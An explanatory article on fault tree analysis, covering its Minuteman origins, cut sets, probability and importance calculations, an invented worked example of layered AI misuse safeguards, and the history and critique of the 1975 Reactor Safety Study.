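# Fault tree analysis of AI catastrophes

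## What is a fault tree, and why start from the catastrophe?

Fault tree analysis is a method for finding out how a system could fail in one particular way. The analyst names a single outcome that must not happen, such as an airliner crash or an accidental missile launch, and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. The resulting diagram, called a fault tree, has that outcome at the top and failures such as stuck valves, wrong commands and human mistakes at the bottom. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman nuclear missile. The aviation, nuclear power and chemical industries later adopted it, and people who worry about catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) have since begun to draw fault trees too.

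The vocabulary is small, and a fire pump is enough to introduce it. Rausand (2005), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, describes a fire water system with two pumps, one engine that drives both of them, and one valve through which all the water must pass. His tree, written as an indented list, looks like this:

- No water from the fire water system, if EITHER
  - the valve is blocked or fails to open, OR
  - no water comes from the two pumps, which requires BOTH
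    - no water from pump 1 (pump 1 fails OR the engine fails), AND
    - no water from pump 2 (pump 2 fails OR the engine fails)

The first line is the top event, the single undesired outcome from which the analyst builds the tree downward. The failures of the valve, the engine and each pump are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Everything in between is an intermediate event. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the gate's inputs occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

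Rausand then redraws the tree with the engine directly under the top event, next to the valve. The two trees are logically identical, but the second makes it much easier to see that the spare pump protects only against a pump failure. If the engine fails, there is no water, however many pumps it drives. Engineers call a set of failures that is just enough to cause the top event a minimal cut set, and the engine failure alone is one. They use fault trees largely to find these sets, from which they also calculate the probability of the top event.

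The two gates also differ in how their inputs relate to the event above them. The inputs of an AND gate, taken together, cause that event, whereas each input of an OR gate is the same event described more narrowly. For example, "the valve is closed because of human error" is a narrower description of "the valve is closed". *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, therefore states that "causality never passes through an OR-gate". This rule helps to find mistakes in a tree. Someone who writes "spark" under an OR gate headed "fire" has named a cause where a narrower description belongs, and has probably forgotten that a fire also needs fuel.

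### Building downward, one step at a time

For each event, the analyst looks for the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes. Beginners neglect the requirement that causes be immediate. A cause is necessary if the event could not happen without it, and the listed causes are sufficient if together they are enough to produce the event.

Vesely and colleagues use a chain of components to show why the analyst should work backward one small step at a time, which their handbook calls the "Think Small" rule. A passes a signal to B and C, either of which can pass it to D, and D passes it to E. The top event is that no signal reaches E. Its immediate cause is "no output from D". Writing "no input to D" instead would leave D's own failure out of the tree, because D may receive a signal and fail to pass it on. "No output from D" has two possible causes: D has failed, or D has received no signal.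 D receives no signal only if B and C both send none, so that event gets an AND gate, and the analyst then treats B and C in the same way.

Each box must also state what the fault is and when it occurs, such as "motor fails to start when power is applied" rather than "motor failure". If the statement does not fit, Vesely and colleagues advise drawing a bigger box. The analyst looks for three kinds of component fault. If a pressure tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld, the fault is primary. If it bursts because the pressure rose above the rating, the fault is secondary. In a command fault, the component works properly but at the wrong time, as when an arming device in a warhead closes early because of a false signal from upstream.

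The analyst also follows a "No Miracles" rule, which forbids counting on a lucky breakdown to stop the accident. If a component would carry the accident forward by working normally, the analyst assumes that it works normally. The tree must also include the failure of any safeguard that would block the accident by working as designed.

The analyst decides where to stop tracing causes. Rausand stops at events that are independent of one another and for which failure data exist. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written around 1963 for the Minuteman missile, set a similar limit: contractors were to go down to the level where they could readily substantiate the probability of failure, at the lowest significant point of contact with other branches. Where a tree stopped depended as much on who was responsible for the equipment as on the data. Seven companies supplied parts of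 the missile system, each had to draw the trees for its own equipment, and an integrating contractor joined them up. One engineer's basic event can therefore be the top event of another's tree. For example, an analyst of a doorbell circuit may stop at "the switch fails to make contact", while the switch's designer would start from that event and look for its causes.

A branch can end at an event whose causes the analyst leaves undeveloped, either because the event matters too little or because information is missing. The handbook uses the same diamond symbol for both cases, so a reader needs to ask which one a given diamond stands for.

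### Why the top event and the boundary come first

The rest of the tree is derived from the top event, so a vague top event weakens the whole analysis. Vesely and colleagues warn that the analysis becomes unmanageable if the top event is too general, and gives too narrow a view of the system if it is too specific. Rausand requires the top event to specify what happens, where and when, such as a fire in the process oxidation reactor during normal operation.

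Engineers have not always agreed on how broad the top event should be. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, uses a power lawnmower as its example. It suggests that "loss of blade retaining nut" would be a likelier top event in practice than injury to the operator, which seems the obvious choice. It would also be likelier than a thrown blade killing a passer-by, which a manufacturer afraid of lawsuits might prefer. For a supersonic airliner, the guide likewise chooses events such as overstressing the airframe at high speed over the destruction of the aircraft. Vesely and colleagues, by contrast, list an airliner crash with several hundred deaths as a suitable top event. A narrow top event gives a tree that a team can finish, but it means somebody has already decided, outside the tree, which causes of the crash deserve attention.

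The Minuteman plan gives a workable definition of a catastrophe. In its worked example, an inadvertent launch means, at the least, that the silo cover is removed and the first stage ignites. Three branches lead to this event: something wrongly starts the final launch sequence from the beginning; random failures produce the launch events without the sequence; or the system enters the sequence partway through, after random failures have produced the effects of the skipped steps. Two competent teams can draw different trees for the same top event. Boeing conceded that its own division of the problem was not the only one possible and defended it as convenient bookkeeping.

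The system also needs a boundary. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a telephone. If the bell is too quiet, the system may only need to include the telephone itself, but if there is static on the line, it also needs to include the cables and perhaps the exchange. Rausand adds that the analyst must decide which external stresses to include, such as lightning, earthquakes, sabotage and war.

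Drawing the system boundary in the wrong place can make the calculated probability badly wrong. Vesely and colleagues give an example in which failures inside the boundary have probabilities of about one in a thousand, and the analyst ignores failures outside it with probabilities of about one in ten thousand. The designers then duplicate the vulnerable parts inside the boundary. If the duplicates fail independently, the calculated probability drops to one in a million. The real probability remains near one in ten thousand because the ignored failures now dominate, so the system looks a hundred times safer than it is. The handbook sharply criticizes calculations that produce figures like 10⁻¹⁶, which it takes to mean only that the system will fail in some way nobody considered.

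The handbook by Vesely and colleagues argues for starting from failure, rather than from a description of the system working well, mainly because people agree more easily about what counts as failure. They may dispute whether an aircraft that flies a little slower than planned is a success, but not whether one in flames on a hillside is a failure. Analyzing failure also tends to take fewer diagrams. Three trees were enough for Minuteman (inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and faulty launch), and Vesely and colleagues report that working through them gave an overview of the whole system, though this was a single, well-documented machine. They also caution that a fault tree covers only the faults that contribute to its top event, and among those only the ones the analyst finds credible.

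### Working forward instead

Other methods work in the opposite direction. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer lists the ways each component can fail and asks how each failure would affect the system. The handbook's example is two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of one in a thousand. If the system fails only when both amplifiers fail, and they fail independently, its failure probability is one in a million.

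But amplifiers fail in more than one way. In the example, 90 per cent of failures are open circuits, which the second amplifier covers. Another 5 per cent are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier makes the whole system fail. The remaining 5 per cent are a mixture, which the handbook cautiously treats as equally serious. Adding up these single failures gives a system failure probability of two in ten thousand, two hundred times the first answer.

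FMEA is good at finding parts whose failure does more damage than their designer expected. It is poorly suited to combinations of failures, which soon become too numerous for a team to work through. A fault tree limits the search to combinations that lead to one chosen outcome. In practice each method informs the other, and Rausand notes that a fault tree often starts from an existing failure mode analysis and a block diagram of the system.

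An event tree also runs forward, from an initiating event through the safeguards that should contain it. If the initiating event is a fire, the tree branches on whether the alarm sounds, whether the fire water system delivers water, and whether the occupants get out in time. Each path through the tree ends in a different outcome, from a scorched wall to many deaths. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path, each conditional on what has already happened. Analysts commonly use event trees and fault trees together because a fault tree can supply these probabilities. For example, the fault tree for the pumps can be used to estimate the probability that the water system fails. An event tree handles several outcomes at once, which a fault tree does not, but it covers only the initiating event that somebody thought to put at its start.

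A bow-tie diagram shows both directions on one page, with the top event, here the fire, in the middle. The causes are on the left, along with the barriers meant to prevent the fire, such as rules on storing solvents. The consequences are on the right, along with the barriers meant to limit them, such as sprinklers and escape routes. The left half serves as a fault tree and the right half as an event tree, usually in less detail than either. Choosing a different top event changes which barriers count as prevention. If the top event is "fire", the pumps limit the damage, but if it is "fire spreads beyond the room", they help to prevent it.

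### From the missile silo to AI

Boeing credits Bell's *Launch Control Safety Study*, dated 15 September 1962, with introducing the fault tree. Ericson's *Fault Tree Analysis* (2000) credits the invention to H. Watson, working with A. Mearns, in about 1961, which is compatible with the Bell date if the report followed the work by a year. In 1963, David Haasl of Boeing, who later co-wrote the handbook, recognized that the technique could be used more widely. Boeing applied it to the entire Minuteman system from 1964 and to commercial aircraft from about 1966. The nuclear industry followed in the 1970s, using fault trees on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and the chemical industry followed in the 1980s. An international standard, IEC 61025, now codifies the method, and according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, many safety frameworks require it, including some for aviation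 software and nuclear instrumentation.

The Minuteman work shows that a team can analyse an accident that has never happened. The engineers had failure rates for electronic parts, and they used a fault tree to connect those parts to an accidental launch. Boeing also credited fault trees with helping to make Minuteman the "safest" intercontinental missile in the Air Force's rating, but Boeing was promoting the technique at the time, and the rating doesn't isolate the effect of the trees from that of the engineers' other work.

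This is much of the appeal for people concerned with AI. There is no record of AI catastrophes to estimate a frequency from, but an analyst can write the feared outcome in one line and ask what would have to go wrong first. The outcomes fall into two broad classes. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system's help, for instance by getting instructions for a biological weapon. Loss of control is harm that occurs because an AI system acts outside human direction and nobody can reliably stop it. The handbook suggests a similar division for a submarine lost at sea, between failure under hostile attack and failure in routine operation.

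Several safeguards stand between today's AI models and such outcomes, and their failures supply many of the events in an AI fault tree. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Filters, often smaller models, screen what users send and what the model returns. The company also monitors accounts for suspicious patterns of use so that it can cut a customer off. Security around the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is meant to prevent theft. A thief could run a copy without the filters and monitoring, and train it to stop refusing. Containment restricts what the system itself can reach, such as networks, passwords and other computers, and matters most for loss of control. When adding these safeguards to a tree, an analyst has to decide at each gate whether the catastrophe requires all of them to fail or only one.

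## How do minimal cut sets turn the diagram into a probability?

To get a probability from a fault tree, the analyst first reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets, like the engine failure that stops both fire pumps, and then combines their probabilities. An invented example is small enough to work through by hand. A company runs an AI model on its own servers. The top event is that someone gets dangerous help from the model, or from a copy of it, and nobody stops that person in time. There are four basic events:

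- R: the model fails to refuse the request
- C: the filter fails to catch the request or the answer
- M: account monitoring fails to flag the user in time
- S: a thief has stolen the model weights

The tree, written as an indented list, is:

- Someone gets dangerous help and nobody stops them in time, which requires BOTH
  - HELP: the dangerous help gets out (R AND C, OR S), AND
  - UNSTOPPED: nobody stops the user (M OR S)

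S appears twice because a stolen copy escapes all three safeguards, so a theft defeats both halves of the protection. The tree also assumes that theft always leads to misuse, which is pessimistic but keeps the example short.

### From gates to cut sets

The standard top-down algorithm for finding the cut sets is MOCUS, short for "method of obtaining cut sets". Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, presents it as a table that starts with only the top event. At each step, the analyst replaces a gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate stay together in one row, because all of them must happen. Each input of an OR gate gets its own row.

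| Gate replaced | Rows after the step |
|---|---|
| Top event (AND) | HELP, UNSTOPPED |
| HELP (OR) | (R AND C), UNSTOPPED; S, UNSTOPPED |
| R AND C | R, C, UNSTOPPED; S, UNSTOPPED |
| UNSTOPPED (OR) | R, C, M; R, C, S; S, M; S, S |

Engineers write OR as a plus sign and AND as multiplication, so the last line of the table becomes RCM + RCS + SM + SS. The two S's in the final term are the same theft, so SS is S. The absorption rule then removes every set that contains a smaller one. RCS describes a theft together with a failed refusal and a failed filter, but the theft alone is enough, and the same goes for SM. This leaves S + RCM, which gives two minimal cut sets, {S} and {R, C, M}.

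This is a modest saving for four events, but early programs had trouble with the task. Vesely and colleagues describe PREP, a 1970 program that could search for cut sets by failing each basic event alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and checking each time whether the top event occurred. MOCUS replaced it in 1972. Another program gave each basic event its own prime number and represented a cut set by the product of its events' primes. If R is 2, C is 3, M is 5 and S is 7, the four rows above become 30, 42, 35 and 7, and the rows for 42 and 35 drop out because both are divisible by 7. On large trees, the products soon became too large for the computer.

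An analyst can also work from the bottom of the tree upward. This usually takes more effort, but it gives the cut sets of every intermediate event as well. Here HELP has the cut sets {S} and {R, C}, and UNSTOPPED has {S} and {M}.

The number of events in a cut set is its order. The theft (S) forms a cut set of order one, so it is a single point of failure. This is hard to see in the original tree, where S appears alongside other events under two different gates and an AND gate joins the two halves. Some design standards forbid any single failure from causing the accident, which, as Vesely and colleagues point out, amounts to forbidding cut sets of order one. The invented company would fail such a standard, and we can tell this without estimating any probabilities.

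The same algebra can find the minimal path sets, which are the smallest sets of events whose absence guarantees safety. If the analyst swaps the AND and OR gates and replaces each failure with its absence, the minimal cut sets of the new tree are the minimal path sets of the old one. The example has three, each combining secure weights with one working safeguard, which can be the refusal, the filter or the monitoring. Any one of these safeguards is enough to stop an ordinary customer, but every set also needs secure weights because the safeguards don't stop someone who steals the model.

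### From cut sets to a number

Suppose that in a single determined attempt to get dangerous help, the refusal fails with probability 0.1, the filter with probability 0.05 and the monitoring with probability 0.2. Suppose also that a stolen copy is already in circulation with probability 0.002. All four numbers are invented, and it is unclear whether anyone could measure them for a real model.

If the events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. For {R, C, M} that is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, and for {S} it is 0.002. Adding the two gives 0.003, or three in a thousand attempts. Independence is an optimistic assumption for {R, C, M}, since one cleverly worded request might get past both the model and the filter.

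This sum, called the rare-event approximation, is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which a stolen copy exists and all three safeguards would have failed anyway. Those cases have a probability of 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002, and subtracting this gives the exact answer, 0.002998.

The general form of this correction is called inclusion-exclusion. With three cut sets, the analyst adds the three probabilities, subtracts the probability of each pair occurring together, and adds back the probability of all three occurring together, because the subtraction removed it one time too many. With more cut sets, the signs continue to alternate. Two cut sets need three terms and three need seven, but twenty need more than a million, so the full calculation is impractical by hand for a large tree.

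The simple sum is usually good enough. Vesely and colleagues put its error at about ten per cent or less when the probabilities are below 0.1, and the sum always errs on the high side. The error grows as failures become more common. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015), a survey of more than 150 papers, gives the example of ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each. The sum is 1, which would mean certain failure, while the true figure is 0.65. In the invented AI tree, if refusal, filter and monitoring each failed nine times in ten, and the chance of a theft were 0.3, the sum would be 1.03, which is too high to be a probability. The exact value would be 0.81. The simple sum is therefore unreliable for trees with weak safeguards.

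As a compromise, Jahanian gives a tighter upper bound, due to Esary and Proschan, which is one minus the product of the probabilities that each cut set does *not* occur. For the example this is 1 − 0.998 × 0.999 = 0.002998, which is exact because the two cut sets have no event in common. When cut sets do share events, the bound is still somewhat high. Ruijters and Stoelinga use the example of a computer that fails if any two of its three memory units fail, where each unit fails with probability 0.1. The true value is 0.028, and the sum gives 0.03. The Esary-Proschan bound is 0.0297, only slightly closer than the sum.

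Calculating the top event's probability gate by gate, without the cut sets, can underestimate it. This method multiplies probabilities at each AND gate and combines them at each OR gate. In the example, HELP has a probability of 0.00699 and UNSTOPPED 0.2016. Multiplying them gives about 0.0014, less than half the true figure.

The calculation wrongly treats the two S's as separate events. It requires one theft to get around the refusal and the filter, and a second, unrelated theft to escape the monitoring, and the chance of both is only four in a million. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an extreme case, an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event with probability 0.1. The gate's probability is 0.1, but multiplying the inputs gives 0.01. Working gate by gate is correct only if no event appears in more than one place. The events that appear in several places are often the ones that matter most,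 because they defeat several safeguards at once.

Forgetting the absorption rule causes the opposite error. Adding the probabilities of RCM, RCS, SM and S gives 0.00341, which is about 14 per cent too high because it counts some thefts two or three times.

### Which event matters most

Importance measures are meant to help the company in the example decide where to spend its limited budget. The Birnbaum importance of a basic event is the probability of the top event if the basic event is certain to happen, minus the probability of the top event if the basic event cannot happen. This is 1 − 0.001, or 0.999, for the theft and 0.01198 − 0.002, or about 0.01, for the refusal.

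The Fussell-Vesely importance measures how much of the top event's probability comes from minimal cut sets that contain a given event. In the simple version that Vesely and colleagues use, the analyst adds up the probabilities of those cut sets and divides by the probability of the top event. This gives 0.002 / 0.003, or about 0.67, for the theft and 0.001 / 0.003, or about 0.33, for the refusal.

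| Event | Invented probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Top event if this event is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, theft | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 1 |
| R, refusal fails | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.33 | 0.012 |
| C, filter fails | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.33 | 0.022 |
| M, monitoring fails | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.007 |

The Fussell-Vesely column adds up to more than 1 because the same cut set counts in full toward the values for the refusal, the filter and the monitoring.

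An event's Birnbaum importance measures how much a given change in its probability would change the total probability. It does not depend on the event's own probability. If the chance of a theft were one in a billion, its Birnbaum importance would still be 0.999, although spending more money to prevent it would hardly be worthwhile. The Fussell-Vesely importance measures how much of the present risk involves the event. Refusal, filter and monitoring have the same share, so halving the failure probability of any one of them would lower the total by 0.0005, and the company might as well choose whichever is cheapest. Halving the chance of a theft would lower the total by 0.001.

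The last column of the table is useful to someone who wants to switch off a safeguard for maintenance. Without the filter, the probability of the top event rises from 0.003 to 0.022, a factor of about seven. This ratio is the filter's "risk achievement worth", one of six importance measures in Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment*. Switching off the monitoring would raise the probability only to 0.007. Removing the filter raises the probability the most because it is the most reliable of the three safeguards in this example.

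The names of these measures are not fully standardized. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a structural form of Birnbaum's measure that needs no probabilities. It is the share of all combinations of working and failed components in which changing the state of one given component would change the outcome. The theft scores 7/8 and each safeguard 1/8. They also define the Fussell-Vesely importance as the share of system failures in which the component has failed, whether or not it contributed. On that definition the refusal scores 0.40 rather than 0.33, because the refusal would have failed anyway in one theft in ten. Someone comparing two published analyses should check which definition each one uses.

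In many trees, a few cut sets account for nearly all of the total probability. Jahanian analyses an industrial shutdown system with sensors, a relay, a logic unit and two valves. It has seven minimal cut sets, all of order two. The failure of both valves accounts for about 95 per cent of the probability that the system does not work, so better sensors would make almost no difference.

### When the tree is too large

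The number of cut sets can grow very quickly with the size of the tree. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets. Analysts have two main ways to handle such large numbers.

The older method is truncation, which discards the cut sets that seem too unlikely to matter. Analysts often drop every set above a certain order. If each component fails about once in a thousand demands, a single failure has a probability of about 10⁻³, a double failure 10⁻⁶ and a triple failure 10⁻⁹, so ignoring the triples seems safe. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 kept only single and double failures when it calculated independent failures, and checked the larger sets only for shared causes.

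In the invented AI tree, dropping every cut set above order two would remove {R, C, M} and with it a third of the risk. The safeguards in the example fail once in five to once in twenty attempts, so a triple failure is not especially rare. Cutting off at a chosen probability instead of a chosen order would avoid this mistake, but it requires estimates for all the basic events at the outset. Either way, as Vesely and colleagues warn, the analyst cannot tell how much probability the discarded cut sets contained. Some programs that calculate the top event's probability directly, without listing cut sets, do keep a running total of how much they discard. After truncation, the rare-event sum is also no longer sure to err on the high side.

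The newer method converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the basic events. For the example, the first question can be whether a thief has stolen the weights. If so, the top event occurs. If not, the next questions are whether the refusal fails, whether the filter fails and whether the monitoring fails, in that order, and the first "no" ends the route at "safe". Only two routes end in the top event. One has a probability of 0.002 and the other 0.998 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.000998. They add up to exactly 0.002998, with no correction for double counting, because no attempt can follow both routes. The theft question also appears only once on any route, which removes the problem with the repeated S.

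The step behind these diagrams is older than the diagrams themselves. In 1981, Vesely and colleagues described it as Shannon's method, which splits a logical expression into the case where one event happens and the case where it does not, then does the same with the next event. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga, programs based on decision diagrams are usually faster than those that manipulate the logical expressions directly. But the size of the diagram depends on the order of the questions. If the refusal comes first and the theft second in the example, the diagram needs five questions instead of four, because the theft question has to appear on both branches. For a small tree in the survey, one order gives a diagram with 13 nodes and another gives 9. No efficient method is known for checking whether an order is the best, and in the worst case the diagram grows exponentially too.

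### When the inputs are uncertain

So far each basic event has had a single probability. Engineers rarely know their inputs that precisely, and Vesely and colleagues say of failure rates that extreme precision "is not required (and is not believed!)". Engineers mostly care whether a rate is nearer to one in a million or one in a hundred thousand.

The simplest check is to rerun the calculation with a low and a high value for one event. Raising R from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the probability of the top event from 0.0025 to 0.0040. Raising S from 0.0002 to 0.02 raises it from 0.0012 to 0.021. The company would therefore learn little from further research into the refusal rate, and more from better evidence about the chance of a theft.

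Monte Carlo sampling varies all the inputs at once. The analyst assigns a distribution to each uncertain probability. A computer then draws one value for every input, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. Suppose the company is 90 per cent confident that R, C and M each lie within a factor of two of their stated values, and that S lies within a factor of ten. Suppose also that each follows a lognormal distribution, so the stated value is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. With enough draws, 90 per cent of the results fall between roughly 0.0009 and 0.021, with a median of about 0.0035.

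The mean is about 0.0066, more than twice the 0.0030 that came from the single values, because the errors do not cancel. If the theft is ten times as likely as the company thought, the probability of the top event rises by 0.018, but if the theft is a tenth as likely, the probability falls by only 0.0018. Entering a best guess for every input therefore does not necessarily give the best guess for the output.

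The analyst also has to decide whether the draws are independent. If the computer draws R, C and M separately, their product mostly stays between 0.0003 and 0.0033, because a high value for one is usually combined with a middling value for another. If the same team made all three estimates and was too optimistic, the draws should rise and fall together, which widens the range to between about 0.0001 and 0.008. Monte Carlo sampling can handle such links, but the analyst has to specify them.

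The meaning of the range also depends on the curves. Vesely and colleagues let a curve represent either the analyst's limited knowledge of one failure rate or real differences between plants. A wide range might therefore mean that the analyst doesn't know how safe the plants are, or that some are much safer than others.

(The name Monte Carlo also covers a different calculation, in which the computer draws failures instead of probabilities. It decides at random whether each component fails, checks whether the top event occurs, and counts. With a true probability of 0.003, a thousand runs would produce only about three failures, so this takes many runs.)

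### Per attempt or per year

The 0.0030 in the example is a probability per attempt. The company's board would probably want a figure per year, and the conversion is easy to get wrong.

Engineers state a probability per demand for failures that happen when a component is used, and a rate per hour or per year for failures that happen as time passes. One machine can have both. In the data that Vesely and colleagues reprint from the Reactor Safety Study, an emergency diesel generator fails to start about 3 times in 100 demands, and once running it fails at a rate of about 0.003 per hour. Which of these is the bigger problem depends on how long the generator has to run. Over ten hours, each contributes a failure probability of about 0.03.

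For a safeguard on standby, how long a fault goes unnoticed can matter more than how often faults occur. In Jahanian's shutdown system, the relay fails 6 times in 100 million hours and each sensor fails 5 times. Relay faults are detected immediately and repaired in eight hours. Sensor faults stay hidden until the next test, and the tests are four years apart, so a fault lasts two years on average. A sensor is therefore about 1,800 times as likely as the relay to be out of action at a given moment, even though it fails slightly less often.

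The same arithmetic would apply to an AI company's filter. If a software update silently disconnected it once every two years, and the company tested it monthly, the filter would be off about 2 per cent of the time. With weekly tests this would fall to about 0.5 per cent.

To get a yearly probability, suppose there are 100 determined attempts a year and, for simplicity, that each gives the three safeguards a new, independent chance to fail. The probability that all three fail together at least once is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. The theft is a single risk shared by all 100 attempts, because they can all succeed if a stolen copy is in circulation that year. Including it raises the yearly probability only to 0.097. Treating the combined 0.002998 as a new risk on every attempt would wrongly give 0.26.

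The average number of successful attempts per year is 0.30 on either calculation, but two-thirds of that average comes from the one year in 500 in which somebody has a stolen copy and every attempt succeeds. If the company cares about the total number of successes, it should therefore guard the weights first. If the top event is "at least one success this year", theft accounts for only about 2 per cent of the probability, and the company should work on its refusals, filter and monitoring instead.

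## How well did fault tree estimates hold up in nuclear power and spaceflight?

The largest early test of fault trees began in 1972, when the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate how often an American power reactor would melt its fuel and how many people that would harm. About 50 water-cooled commercial reactors had run for a total of some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a meltdown, so nobody could estimate the rate by counting past cases. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people, including fault tree analysts from Boeing, for three years. Their report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is usually called WASH-1400, after its document number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic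 risk assessment (PRA), the use of fault trees, event trees and related models to estimate the probabilities and consequences of accidents.

### One melt in 20,000 reactor-years

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it melts if the cooling fails for long enough. Rasmussen's team therefore started each event tree with either a break in the cooling system or a "transient", meaning any other disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down. Each plant had about ten transients a year.

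In the team's simplified example, a large pipe breaks. The tree then branches on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the systems that trap radioactivity work, and whether the containment building holds. Four yes-or-no branches give 16 paths, but many are impossible. If the power is out, none of the other systems can run, so that path needs no further branches. In a fuller tree for a pipe break, this pruning reduced 128 paths to 17.

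Fault trees supplied the probabilities for most of the remaining branches. For example, the safety systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for their controls, so losing either one disables them. The alternating current fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators fail.

One accident sequence shows how event trees and fault trees fit together. Outside power fails about 0.2 times a year. The auxiliary pumps that must then carry heat away fail with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the chance that nobody restores outside power within about an hour is 0.2. Multiplying these gives 6 × 10⁻⁶ core melts per year. While outside power is available, the same pumps fail with probability of only 4 × 10⁻⁵. In the fault tree, much of the difference came from a diesel generator shared by two reactors, which could serve only one of them in a blackout. An analyst who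 used the ordinary pump figure in the event tree would have underestimated the frequency of core melts by a factor of almost four.

The main results for the pressurized water reactor, one of the two plants that the team analysed, were:

| What starts the accident | Core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Small break, equivalent to a hole of ½ to 2 inches | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Break of 2 to 6 inches | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
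| Large break, over 6 inches | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Loss of outside power, followed by loss of heat removal | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two valves in a row fail and let full reactor pressure into low-pressure pipes | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total for this plant was 6 × 10⁻⁵. The rows add up to less because the table leaves out lesser sequences and the team combined whole ranges of values rather than single numbers. The total for the other plant, a boiling water reactor, was 3 × 10⁻⁵. The team averaged the two to 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

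The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that in 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts about the probability of a severe accident. It settled on around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that no one knew the exact value or ever would. By the 1970s people often quoted the same figure for core melts. Rasmussen's team estimated a probability fifty times higher, mainly because they found that small breaks and transients contributed more than large breaks.

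The row with the two valves shows a weak point that the trees exposed. If one valve stuck open, nobody at the plant could detect it, and one more failure would then cause the accident. The escaping water would carry radioactivity outside the containment building, so this sequence dominated the probability of a large release, although it made up less than a tenth of the core-melt total. The team calculated that testing the valves every month would make the double failure about 20 times less likely. Monthly testing would still be good advice if the 4 × 10⁻⁶ estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

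### Borrowed failure rates

Two hundred reactor-years were too few to give failure rates for most components. The team borrowed rates from other industrial facilities, such as coal and oil power stations and chemical plants, and raised them for parts that would need to work in radiation and hot steam. It used reports of incidents at nuclear plants mostly to check the borrowed rates. Data on human error were so sparse that the team relied partly on judgment.

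The team assigned each rate a range instead of a single value. The top of the range was usually 10 or 100 times the bottom, and in a few cases 1,000 times. The team represented each range with a lognormal distribution and combined the distributions by Monte Carlo sampling. The resulting upper bound for the core-melt frequency was 3 × 10⁻⁴, only six times the central estimate.

For the two reactor systems with enough operating history for a comparison, the predicted failure rate was within about a factor of two of the observed rate. Commercial and military power reactors had together run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public. The team took this as a sign that the rate of such accidents was below one in a thousand per reactor-year. But a record like this is about equally likely whether the rate is one in 100,000 or one in a million, so it provided little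 evidence about the accuracy of the team's estimate.

Some inputs were little more than compromises between extremes. Suppose an earthquake has a one in a thousand chance of disabling any given safety system. The chance that it disables two is between one in a million, if the systems fail independently, and one in a thousand, if they always fail together. The team chose 3 in 100,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, though nothing about reactors or earthquakes favors that value.

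The executive summary, which most readers relied on, showed little of this. According to the summary, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people, and 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill a thousand. It put the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities at a factor of five either way. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission post on the project's history, concedes that the team presented these numbers with an assurance that "belied" their uncertainty.

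### The Lewis review

After scientists and members of Congress criticized the study, the commission asked seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the combination of fault trees and event trees sound, and wanted the commission to use it more widely and sooner. But they also concluded that the error bounds on the study's probabilities were, in general, "greatly understated".

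They could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, or how much wider the bounds should have been. They blamed thin data, shared-cause failures that nobody knew how to quantify, and poor statistics, including "the invention and use of wrong statistical methods". Some errors, such as any accident sequences the team missed, would have made reactors look too safe, while others, such as giving no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, would have made them look too dangerous. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when an interviewer asked whether the findings might be right but there was no way to measure whether they were.

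In March 1975, after the team had circulated its draft, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had to improvise when a fire burned through electrical cables. The team had judged, without a calculation, that fires would add little to the risk. After the fire, it roughly calculated that fires would cause about 1 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year, a fifth of the figure for all other causes. Because this fell within its uncertainty range, the team kept its original judgment, though it warned that the calculation rested on one particular fire. Lewis and colleagues remained unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed so little.

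Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in the group, went further. He doubted that any use of the method could give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had already shown. If he was right, fault trees cannot establish that the total risk from a reactor is tiny, though they can still rank the dangers within it.

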